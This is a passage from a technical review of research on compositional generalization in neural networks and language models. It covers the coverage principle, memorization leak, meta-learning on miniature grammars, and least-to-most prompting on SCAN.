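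When Arora and colleagues also kept only μ and h(A,B,C) in the later layers, accuracy rose above the unmodified model's 85.4%. They suggest that the other terms may interfere with the calculation. If so, a model can have the right structure, use it, and still make mistakes because of other information in the same vector. But these experiments do not include a compositional split, so they don't show whether interference explains failures on new combinations.

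The importance of interaction terms seems to conflict with a result about images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that a model can recognize unseen combinations only if each vector is a sum of separate, perpendicular contributions from its concepts. They found this structure to a limited degree in CLIP and two other kinds of vision model, and more of it was associated with better generalization. Perhaps the results differ because recognizing a red car only requires a model to keep "red" and "car" readable, whereas finding the missing month requires a calculation that depends on all three inputs together.

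### Interchangeable parts

If a system builds wholes from parts, it should be able to replace a part with another that means the same thing. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this with soft prompts, which are learned vectors added before a model's input while its weights stay unchanged. Each soft prompt taught the model one operation. For example, moving the first digit to the end turns 26647378 into 66473782, and swapping neighboring digits then gives 66747328.

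Most skills worked well alone. When the model had to apply two in one pass through the prompt, it averaged at most 7.6% accuracy in each of the seven setups. When a second call applied the other skill to the first result, accuracy was 88–100%. Retraining each skill alongside a particular partner skill raised median one-pass accuracy to 98.0% on one Qwen model and 95.3% on another. But accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, respectively, with a replacement partner that had learned the same operation independently, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone.

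The retrained skills had apparently adapted to the particular vectors beside them, not to the operations that those vectors performed. Compositional structure therefore seems more likely to be missing than present but unused. However, soft prompts are a harsh test because, unlike ordinary words, they have not been used in varied contexts throughout pretraining. Kim and colleagues' models also struggled with new embeddings, partly because the vectors themselves were unfamiliar. The digit skills reached a median accuracy of 100% when combined with previously learned operations that had appeared beside them in training. Interventions on the model's activations did not identify a single cause of the failures.

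## How much of the space of combinations training must cover

A part may work only in combinations like those it has already appeared in, as the digit skills did. Training can't cover every combination, because ten operations can form 1,000 chains of three and a million chains of six. Fine-tuning datasets cover far fewer, so it matters how many combinations, and which ones, a model must be trained on before it can handle the rest.

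### Swapping fragments that give the same result

Some researchers have long suspected that networks recognize pieces of problems they have seen before rather than composing at all. Dziri and colleagues observed in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that transformers solve compositional tasks by matching pieces of the required computation to familiar ones. Chang, Park and colleagues worked out how far this kind of pattern matching can generalize in *The Coverage Principle* (2025).

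Suppose a learner sees only complete two-hop questions and their answers, such as "Imagine, performer, spouse" with the answer "Yoko Ono", and never sees the bridge entity. If "Jealous Guy, performer, spouse" has the same answer, the learner has some evidence that "Imagine, performer" and "Jealous Guy, performer" are interchangeable. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same result in all of them. The context is the rest of the input, which here is "spouse". A dataset's coverage consists of its own inputs and every input that can be reached from them by one or more swaps of functionally k-equivalent fragments.

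The table applies this to four songs by John Lennon, with k = 1. The column headings give the last word of the question.

| Song | spouse | birth year | birthplace | mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | in training | one swap | in training | unreachable |
| Jealous Guy | in training | in training | one swap | unreachable |
| Woman | one swap | in training | two swaps | unreachable |
| Mind Games | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | in training |

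"Imagine" and "Jealous Guy" share the answer "Yoko Ono", and "Jealous Guy" and "Woman" share "1940". To find the birthplace of the performer of "Woman", the learner can replace "Woman" with "Jealous Guy" and then with "Imagine", whose answer appeared in training. "Mind Games" shares no context with the other songs, so the data give no evidence that it has the same performer. Every song and every relation occurs in training, so a compositional split could test any of the ten missing questions, but six of them can't be answered by such replacements. If the learner needs two shared contexts for each replacement, none of the ten can be answered this way.

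According to the coverage principle, if a learner generalizes only through such swaps, its training data does not constrain its answers outside the coverage. This is nearly true by definition. The more interesting question is whether transformers generalize only in this way.

Chang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on two-step tasks. Each step looked up its answer in a random table, so the model had no other regularities to exploit. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test item built from familiar table entries at k = 1. But even with 10,000 examples, the model learned items with few supporting contexts much more slowly than items with many, and some of those with few still lagged after 50,000 passes through the data.

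Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance (2%). This is weak evidence for the principle, because those items depended on random table entries that never appeared in training, so no learner could have inferred them. The differences within the coverage are better evidence, since the number of supporting contexts predicted which items the model would learn first. The model's vectors for fragments with the same intermediate value were also more similar when training gave more evidence that the fragments were interchangeable.

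The principle counts only swaps that leave the answer unchanged, which is just one way to generalize. It doesn't explain how a model could get from "walk twice" to "jump twice", which require different actions. Chang and colleagues mention two other ways. A model can exploit a property of a function, for instance that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or it can reuse one operation in several places. Looped transformers reuse operations, which may be why some of them could chain facts that had never appeared in combinations.

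### How the data requirement grows

A later version of the work, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, proves how much data a pattern matcher needs. If there are n symbols and the learner requires k shared contexts, the number of random training examples needed to handle every new combination of familiar table entries grows roughly as

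n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases. In experiments, the exponent was 2.26 for two-step tasks, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the data requirement by about 4.8. For three-step tasks, it was 2.58. Using a larger model didn't lower the two-step exponent, which was 2.13 with 68 million parameters and 2.28 with 1.5 billion.

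Each step is a table with n² entries, so showing every entry once takes on the order of n² examples. Compared with that, chaining two steps multiplies the requirement by about √n at most. The number of possible questions grows faster, as n³, so the share that training must include shrinks as n grows. With 50 symbols, accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100% at about 20,000 examples, or a third of the roughly 61,000 available combinations. If the measured exponent holds, 100 symbols would require only about a fifth of the combinations.

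Random tables are also a hard case. Real relations have regularities, and a model that learns them doesn't have to see every entry.

### When one input affects the answer twice

Pattern matching has more trouble when an input affects the answer by more than one route, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. Suppose an item and a country determine a tax band, and the final charge depends on the band, the delivery speed and the country. Toys in France and books in Japan might both be in band B. They would be interchangeable if the country mattered only through the band, but it also affects the charge directly, so swapping them can change the answer. Training can show that toys in France are interchangeable with books in France, but it cannot show that band B in France is the same as band B in Japan.

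A pattern matcher should therefore learn a separate version of band B for each country, and the transformers did something similar. On a task with this structure, they failed to reach full accuracy even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations, far more than they needed for the ordinary two-step task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but its vectors still clustered by the pair of intermediate value and repeated input, and hardly at all by the intermediate value alone.

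That model handled nearly all new combinations without forming the reusable intermediate value that a compositional solution would have. The logit lens could easily miss such a value. Training the models to write the intermediate value before the answer improved accuracy, but it stayed below 100% under conditions where models reached 100% on the ordinary two-step task.

Chang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that path ambiguity may contribute to language models' difficulties with planning, where an early choice can affect the outcome in several ways.

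### What a trained readout can add up

A model can fail on new combinations even if its representations already separate the parts cleanly. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyze kernel models, which keep their representations fixed and train only a linear readout. The output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the fixed vector for input x and w contains the trained weights. Their analysis assumes that the similarity between two vectors depends only on how many parts the inputs share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square, and less similar to a blue square.

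They prove that such a model can only add up contributions from individual parts and from combinations of parts that occurred together in training. For a pair (a, b) in the training data, the output is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

The last term lets the model memorize any answer. For a new pair, that term is missing, so the output is f₁(a) + f₂(b).

This is enough for a task where the answer is the sum of the hidden numbers that two symbols stand for, because f₁ and f₂ can map each symbol to its number. It is also enough to infer from A > B and B > C that A > C, because the model can give each item a rank, then add the first item's rank to the negative of the second's.

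It is not enough for a task that looks much the same, deciding whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose a positive output means "same" and a negative one means "different". Training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E, E matches F, and B does not match E. By simple logic, this settles four new pairs:

- A and C match, so f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0.
- D and F match, so f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0.
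- A and F don't match, so f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0.
- D and C don't match, so f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0.

The first two sums and the last two have the same total, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). That total must be positive for the first two conditions to hold and negative for the last two, so no contributions can satisfy all four, however much other data the model is given.

### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

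Even when a sum can solve the task, training may find the wrong sum. Gradient descent tends to spread the weights over every useful feature. If the representation encodes pairs as well as single parts, the pair term f₁₂ supplies part of the answer that f₁ and f₂ could supply alone. New pairs have no such term, so that part of the answer is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

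For the addition task, they calculate its size. Let p be the number of symbols that training shows with every possible partner, and let S measure how strongly the representation encodes each single part. S is 0.5 if it encodes only single parts, and lower if it also encodes pairs. When the hidden numbers average zero, both overall and among those p symbols, the model multiplies the correct answer to every new pair by

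m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model answers 4 when the right answer is 6. With p = 5, m rises to 0.91. More combinations shrink the error but don't remove it. An exact-match score would count nearly all of these answers as wrong, although the model has learned the rule except for a constant factor.

The other failure, shortcut bias, depends on which combinations are missing. Suppose each of two features points to answer A or B, and a context determines which feature to follow. Suppose also that training leaves out every case in which the first feature points to B and the second to A.

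| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | training |
| A | B | A | B | training |
| B | B | B | B | training |
| B | A | B | A | test |

In training, the answer is A two thirds of the time in context 1 and B two thirds of the time in context 2. A model can therefore get most answers from the context alone and memorize the exceptions, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer on every test case. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models scored either 100% or 0%, depending on how strongly their representations encoded the context, the pairs and the full combinations. When training included some of the missing cases, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and many more models succeeded.

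Lippl and Stachenfeld also found both failures in ordinary deep networks, including vision transformers, that they trained on combinations of images. The networks gave compressed answers to new additions, but less so when they had seen more combinations. On the task in the table, the networks scored below chance, but above chance when training left out fewer cases.

Whether this happens when people fine-tune language models depends on how much fine-tuning changes the representations. The theory is exact when the representations stay fixed. It can also approximate the training of a full network whose internal features hardly change, which is more likely when the network is very wide or starts with large weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite earlier research in which kernel models accurately described fine-tuning under certain conditions. The theory seems most likely to apply to brief fine-tuning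 that changes the weights only slightly. It doesn't describe long training that builds new features, such as the vectors for bridge entities that Zhang and colleagues' transformer gradually learned to reuse. It also doesn't cover inputs of varying length, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on large language models.

### When more data and larger models are enough

Ordinary networks can learn to compose if training covers the combinations well. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, showed this with multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers without attention. In their main experiments, each task is defined by a weighted sum of a few weight matrices, called modules, from a larger set. The sum forms one layer of a small network. The perceptron receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce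 the small network's output.

When there were 16 modules and each task used up to three, the perceptrons predicted the outputs of held-out tasks with an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. This held for six kinds of task description, including one that consisted only of examples. Training on more tasks and using larger networks both helped. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

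Larger networks could have used their capacity to memorize more tasks instead. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for a fixed level of accuracy, a network can perform every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The capacity needed to memorize the tasks separately would grow exponentially with the number of modules each task combines. The proof does not show that training will find the compact solution.

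Success also depended on which combinations the training included. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with one another. If modules 1 to 8 never occur alongside modules 9 to 16, the data fits more than one rule for mixing the two groups. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but accuracy dropped noticeably when a few were rare. This drop resembles the failure of Karmim and colleagues' models on people whose facts never appeared in combinations.

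These results conflict with the coverage principle less than they seem to. In both studies, the share of combinations that training had to cover shrank as the space grew. Redhardt and colleagues' modules also combine by addition, a regularity that a network can learn and apply to new cases, whereas a random table has to be learned entry by entry. In natural language, some combinations are probably more like the additive modules and others, such as idioms, more like the random table.

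Adding data that repeats the same combinations is much less useful than adding new combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained vision models while separately varying the amount of data, the number of concepts and the coverage of their combinations. They found that generalization to new combinations was driven by the diversity of the data, not by its amount alone.

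Larger models don't necessarily help either if the fine-tuning data stays the same. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2022) on turning sentences into formal notation. Fine-tuning larger pretrained models generally left accuracy on out-of-distribution tests flat or lowered it. When the models were instead given examples in the prompt, accuracy rose with model size but remained below that of smaller fine-tuned models. Those models are several generations old, so the comparison may have changed.

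### New sequences that compute familiar functions

Some successes may come from test items that only look new. Taking the most common letter of a string and then sorting the result gives the same answer as sorting first and then taking the most common letter. A model that has learned one order can answer the other without combining anything. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call this composition equivalence in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* and argue that it explains most of the apparent success of models that answer directly.

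Coverage, as Chang and colleagues use the term, is about fragments of an input that are interchangeable within one task, whereas composition equivalence is about whole sequences of operations that amount to the same task.

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of two to six functions applied to strings of letters. In one dataset, each of the six functions replaces every letter with another according to a random table, so different sequences almost never compute the same thing. In the other, the functions are sorting, joining two strings, extracting vowels, shifting letters along the alphabet, listing the distinct letters of two strings, and finding the most common letter. Many sequences of these functions produce the same output, at least for some inputs. In the basic test, the models trained on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and were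 tested on the other 20%.

With the random substitutions, models that answered directly scored 0% on new sequences of every length. Even after learning 24 of the 30 possible pairs of functions almost perfectly, they failed on the rest. A 12-layer model did no better than the usual three-layer one. Models that also learned to write each intermediate string were nearly perfect. When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that does nothing, so that many test sequences had an exact equivalent in training, the models that answered directly became nearly perfect too.

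High coverage of sequences was therefore not enough for direct answers, possibly because six functions provide little evidence that one can be swapped for another. Any two functions in the first position can share at most four functions in the second, and Chang and colleagues' model learned slowly from so few shared contexts.

For the string functions, Pruthi and colleagues compared the outputs of function sequences on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the inputs, and treated each connected group as an equivalence class. They then varied how many test sequences shared a class with a training sequence. These are the direct models' scores for sequences of six functions.

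| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The figures depend heavily on how closely two sequences must match to count as equivalent. When Pruthi and colleagues required 95% agreement instead of 1%, accuracy with no shared classes was 84%, because many partly equivalent sequences were then divided between training and test. The 1% threshold avoids this, but it may remove more than the equivalence between training and test sequences. One of its classes consists mostly of sequences that end by shifting letters, and another of sequences that end by joining strings, so keeping a whole class out of training also removes many examples of a function in a particular position. The random substitutions are cleaner evidence, since an ordinary random split was enough to bring the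 accuracy of direct answers down to zero.

Position matters in its own right. Pruthi and colleagues measured what they call module coverage by comparing how often each function appears at each position in training and in the test. If a function has share p of a position in training and share q in the test, the shift at that position is

Σ q log(q / p),

summed over the functions and then averaged over positions. It is zero when the shares match, and it becomes large when the test relies on functions that training rarely put there. At the strongest setting, the sampling weights gave three of the six functions 99.5% of a position in training but only 0.5% in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, both for direct answers and for models that wrote the intermediate strings.

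Skewed sampling also reduced the number of distinct training sequences from 360 to as few as 50, so Pruthi and colleagues trained other models on equally few sequences without the shift. This loss of variety accounted for part of the drop with the string functions, but nearly all of the drop with the random substitutions came from the shift.

Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it computes something that no training combination does. Fu and Liu's compositional split doesn't require this, so a model could pass a test based on it by recognizing a familiar function described differently. Similarly, Ma and Anand's model learned almost no composition from two-operation programs that a single operation could replace.

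Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the output of real programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems with several solutions to each. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and trained on four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, but only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just linking names to answers. But solutions to the same problem often share code as well as purpose, and they acknowledge that equivalence may not be the only reason for the gain.

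## Training on many small grammars to teach composition

Composition can be taught by training on more combinations, or by repeatedly changing what the parts mean so that memorizing particular combinations doesn't help. Meta-learning for compositionality does the latter by training a network on many small artificial grammars, each of which it has to infer from a few examples in its input.

### How the training works

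Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 grammars. The training repeats these steps:

1. A program creates a random grammar with seven made-up words. Four of them stand for colors, and the other three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colors of the words around them.
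2. The program writes expressions in this grammar and puts 14 of them, with their answers, into the network's input. These are the study examples.
3. The network also receives a new expression from the same grammar, called a query, and has to produce the right sequence of colors. Each grammar has ten queries.
4. The program moves on to another grammar, in which the same words have different meanings.

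A miniature grammar might have these study examples, followed by a query:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif kiki dax | RED GREEN |
| lug fep kiki wif | ? |

The fourth line suggests that "fep" repeats the color before it three times, and the fifth suggests that "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. "Lug fep" is therefore BLUE BLUE BLUE, and the answer to the query is GREEN BLUE BLUE BLUE. As with "jump" in SCAN, the examples show "lug" only by itself.

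In the next grammar, "fep" might mean YELLOW and "dax" might mean "repeat twice". Remembering that "dax" meant RED doesn't help the network, so it has to learn to work out meanings from examples and combine them.

Lake and Baroni trained their network to imitate answers token by token, using the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, but they also included the study examples in the input. Anything it learned about composition therefore came from the changing grammars and not from a reward for whole answers.

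The network also has to answer the study examples themselves, which it can do by copying. In a later replication, accuracy on new queries fell from about 95% to 69% without this task.

The weights stay fixed after training, so the method trains a network to do in-context learning. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) suggest that "pretraining" might be a better name for the method, because other common meta-learning methods keep adjusting the weights on each new task.

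### The claim of human-like systematicity

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task, with 14 study examples and ten queries from a grammar kept out of the network's training. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The best network from ten training runs answered every query correctly when it gave its most likely answer, and 82.4% correctly when it sampled answers according to their probabilities. The same kind of transformer, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples alone, scored 0% in all ten runs.

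Lake and Baroni concluded that a standard neural network can be as systematic as people, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They also argued that the network makes human-like mistakes. Both people and the network sometimes gave one color for each word, as if "fep" were a color too.

The network matched human accuracy partly by design. People were right about 80% of the time, so Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answers to about 20% of the training queries with the kinds of mistakes people make. The network's mix of mistakes didn't match people's very closely, since one-color-per-word answers made up 56.3% of its errors but only 24.4% of theirs. A rule-based model with the same mistakes built in predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The 100% score is more impressive because it shows the network could recover the right answers despite the deliberate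 mistakes in its training data.

Lake and Baroni also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS. They shuffled word meanings within the existing training data instead of inventing new grammars. For example, "jump" might mean WALK in one set of examples and LOOK in the next. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, composed "jump" commands | 0.7% | 99.8% |
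| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, familiar words in new roles | 93.9% | 99.1% |

These are large gains, but shuffling also makes the "jump" test easier. It puts "jump" into commands such as "jump twice" during training, usually with the wrong meaning, whereas in the original split's training data the word appears only by itself. The researchers also chose which words to shuffle, so the network didn't have to learn that "jump" and "walk" belong to the same category.

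Meta-learning scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on the three structural tests in COGS. Shuffling words doesn't train a network on longer outputs or new sentence structures.

### Practice with spatial transformations

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on visual puzzles. Each example shows colored objects on a 10 × 10 grid before and after a change. A hidden grammar links three features to three changes. For instance, objects of a certain shape might rotate clockwise, those of a certain color might move one cell right, and those that share the grid with a certain marker might grow to the left.

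The main test has 12 study examples, two for each single change and two for each pair of changes. The query shows an object with all three features, so the model has to combine all three changes. In an easier test, the model sees three examples of the full combination. The table gives the share of grids that each model got exactly right.

| Model | Full combination shown | Only single changes and pairs shown |
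|---|---|---|
| Small network with meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter puzzle model | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| Puzzle model with test-time training | not tested | 78.2% |

The small network has 5.7 million parameters and averaged 86.7% on the main test across four ways of dividing the data. But it had been trained on 82,908 sets of examples in the same format, with ten queries each, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini were given only the prompt. The comparison is therefore between a model trained for this task and three general-purpose models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

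The puzzle model is a better comparison. Its developers had fine-tuned it on many similar grid puzzles for their winning entry in a 2024 competition. It still scored below 1% until Mondorf and colleagues used test-time training, which fine-tunes a model further on the study examples from the test problems. That raised its score to 78.2%, almost the same as the small network's. The low scores therefore seem to come largely from a lack of practice with this kind of problem, and are probably weak evidence of what a language model could learn to do.

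The general models' mistakes resemble those that Liu and colleagues found when prompts mixed simple and composite examples. In over 30% of its errors, o3-mini applied only one of the three changes.

The test combinations were only slightly new to the small network. The puzzles use five kinds of change, which form ten possible sets of three, and the network trained on eight of them. Any two kinds of change therefore appeared together in at least one of those eight. The network was also much better at extending pairs to triples than at building triples from single changes. Average accuracy fell only to 75.3% when the study examples left out the single changes, but it fell to 21.0% when they left out the pairs, with large differences between data splits.

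### New queries in the original grammar

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reported examples in which Lake and Baroni's approach failed to compose reliably. In 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one of the original networks more thoroughly. They chose a version trained only on correct answers, without the deliberate human-like mistakes, so imitation of people can't explain its errors.

They kept the grammar and study examples from the original test, generated 100 new queries, and tried each one with every assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 queries right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

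The queries use made-up words, but one of the difficult ones has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" means RED BLUE RED, "blue thrice" means BLUE BLUE BLUE, and "after" puts the second part first. The correct answer is BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED, which the network gave 46% of the time.

Its accuracy also depended on which color the study examples show only by itself (blue here). Accuracy was 62% when this color was green but 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the study examples, which Lake suggested in case their original order was the problem, raised overall accuracy to 64%, but the scores for different colors still ranged from 41% to 76%. A network that had learned the rules wouldn't do worse because of a particular color.

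Goodale and Mascarenhas also point out that the network correctly answered a very similar query, equivalent to "blue surround blue after blue thrice". This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because the correct answer is BLUE six times, so the network could put the parts in the wrong order and still get it right.

They then changed "thrice" to mean other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn to repeat a color two to eight times, though less reliably as the number grew. It couldn't learn to repeat a color nine times or output it once. Every function it saw in training had produced between two and eight colors. With rules outside this range, it often couldn't even copy an answer from the study examples.

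Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any functions that produce exactly four items. It could not reliably learn "four times", even though its training included functions that produce fewer items and functions that produce more. The network seems to have learned each number of repetitions more or less separately, much as Zhang and colleagues' transformer learned the second step of a two-hop question separately for each fact.

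### Longer queries and chains of rules

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the transformer and tested it on the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. It answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly, about the same as the original networks.

Most of those queries are easy, which may be why the average is so much higher than Goodale and Mascarenhas's results suggest. Of the 200 grammars, 178 combine three function rules whose forms had already appeared together, with different words, in a training grammar. In training, 69% of the queries have two to four words and 76.5% use at most one function. The validation queries are similar.

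Willkomm and colleagues then varied the length of the queries while keeping the answers within the training limit of eight colors. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word queries, the longest allowed in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word queries. Longer queries can also involve harder rules, so the researchers repeated the test with the same grammars and study examples at each length. On queries that use at least one function, accuracy still fell from 92.7% with three words to 67.1% with eight.

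The network was also sensitive to the number of study examples. It had always trained with 14, and when given 40, it got only about 2% of new queries right. It could hardly copy the study examples either, so the longer input itself seems to have caused the errors.

The network scored 95% on 19 rules that paired familiar input and output patterns in new ways, about the same as on rules from training. However, examples of these rules look just like examples of rules it was trained on, so this is weak evidence that it can learn new ones. Accuracy fell from 94% to 45% when a function came before its color word instead of after it. The network also never inferred that a word stood for two colors. When its examples implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, it could reproduce all of them and still output a single color for "dax".

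The strongest evidence against systematic composition comes from queries that chain two functions. The function f swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, while g leaves the order unchanged. In the table, the words a, b, c and d stand for the colors A, B, C and D.

| Query | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a f b g c | B C A | 100% |
| b c a f d | D B C A | 98.8% |
| a f b g c f d | D B C A | 0% |

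The first query is the inner part of the third. The second query replaces that part with words for its correct result, leaving only the final swap. The network could do each step but got all 5,000 full queries wrong. It correctly answered every query of the same length that used f three times, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

About 80% of the retrained network's answers were D C B A, which no grouping of the words can produce under the two rules, so a grouping error alone can't explain these answers. The network had apparently treated g as another f. The correct grouping depends on which function takes priority, and the network had to infer this from the study examples. Willkomm and colleagues checked that the examples allowed only one answer within the family of grammars used in training.

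The original network without human-like mistakes also scored 0% on these full queries, but about 90% of its answers matched some other grouping of the words. It may therefore have applied both functions correctly in the wrong order. This failure is milder, but the network was still inconsistent, because it grouped the words correctly in the shorter query.

### The training distribution and human error

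Lake and Baroni anticipated some of these failures in 2023. They wrote that meta-learning works when a new grammar and its queries resemble those in training, but that it won't by itself let a standard network handle grammars of a different kind. This limit accounts for the failures on nine repetitions, functions in new positions and queries that are too long.

Willkomm and colleagues argue that it doesn't account for the decline between two and eight words or the failure to chain two functions, since these queries stay within the limits of the training data. Rarity can't fully explain these failures either, though long queries with several functions were rare in training even within those limits. On queries that apply one function to single words, the network scored 94–99% for functions that output two to eight items, although the longest outputs were several hundred times less common than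 the shortest. A system that had learned to apply rules repeatedly also shouldn't need much practice with every arrangement of them.

Another defense is that people make mistakes too. They got about a fifth of the original queries wrong, and Lake and Baroni claimed only that the network is as systematic as people. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the two-function chains or the unfamiliar types of rule. To match the network, people would have to fail every full query while answering its parts almost perfectly. That seems unlikely, though some people would probably group the words incorrectly. Goodale and Mascarenhas similarly expect that people who had seen other numbers of repetitions would have no trouble with "four times".

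The two sides also disagree about what would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni explain systematicity as the result of practice, and note that children get better at learning and combining words as they grow. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that nothing in the method guarantees systematic behavior or explains it when it appears. The new failures strengthen this objection, because practice produced a network that can do both parts of a task but not the whole task. These failures don't undo the gains on SCAN and COGS, where practice clearly taught the network to use familiar words in new commands and sentences.

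### Implications for large language models

Lake and Baroni suggest alternating a language model's ordinary training with meta-learning on new words, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues' training on made-up word endings was similar, but it did not reliably improve larger models on other composition tasks. This result and the sharp limits of the small networks suggest that practice with one family of grammars mostly teaches a model to handle that family. Neither 2026 critique tested whether practice with a much wider range of grammars would remove the failures or only shift them to other cases.

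Ordinary pretraining may already provide some of this practice. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task using only a prompt. The small transformer scored 0% without meta-learning, so GPT-4 must have learned something useful from text. Goodale and Mascarenhas take the 58% score as a sign that broad training isn't enough, since people did better, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

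The small networks' failures don't show that large language models fail in the same way. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that the size and variety of a language model's training data could hide similar problems, but their experiments used small networks with a vocabulary of only nine words and six colors. Doubling the width of their transformer's layers from the standard size raised accuracy by just 2.1 points, so a slightly larger network probably wouldn't solve the problem, but that result is weak evidence about a pretrained model thousands of times larger.

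The small network also had to answer directly. It could do each step of the two-function test, but it could not write down the first result and read it back, as a language model can.

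## Written reasoning steps and the abilities of current models

A language model that writes down an intermediate result can use it as input for the next step. This splits a two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", into two single lookups.

| Form | Input to the network | What the layers must do | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Imagine, performer, spouse | Find John Lennon, then use an internal vector to look up his spouse | Yoko Ono |
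| Written steps, first pass | Imagine, performer, spouse | Find John Lennon | John Lennon |
| Written steps, second pass | Imagine, performer, spouse, John Lennon | Look up the spouse of someone named in the input | Yoko Ono |

When the model writes out its steps, Lennon's name enters the second pass at the first layer, so the lower layers can do the lookup that the upper layers must do in a direct answer. This is probably why Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models could often chain new facts by writing out the steps, even when their direct answers were no better than chance.

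Errors still accumulate when a model writes out its reasoning steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step chain correctly only about 60% of the time. The model also has to select the right steps to write.

### Least-to-most prompting on SCAN

One early solution was to put the breakdown into steps in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used eight examples to show a model how to divide SCAN commands into shorter ones, and 14 more to show how to turn short commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the parts of "look around right thrice and walk twice":

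1. look right
2. look around right
3. look around right thrice
4. walk twice

The model translates these in order, and each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. When it reaches "look around right thrice", it can copy its answer for "look around right" from the prompt three times.

With this method, a GPT-3 model called code-davinci-002 got 99.7% of SCAN's length split right. It scored 16.2% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt containing the same 14 translation examples, so the gain came from the decomposition. Two other GPT-3 models scored 76.0% and 60.7% with least-to-most prompting.

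The model could apply known rules to longer commands, but it didn't have to discover the rules or the plan. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, and Zhou and colleagues chose the translation examples to cover all the commands' meanings. They also let the model write shorthand such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded into actions, so the model never had to write out a long sequence. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt used the same shorthand, so the shorthand doesn't explain the difference in scores.

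The best model failed on only 13 commands. In one, it correctly wrote "run around right" as a turn and a run repeated four times, but then wrote nine repetitions for "thrice" instead of twelve.

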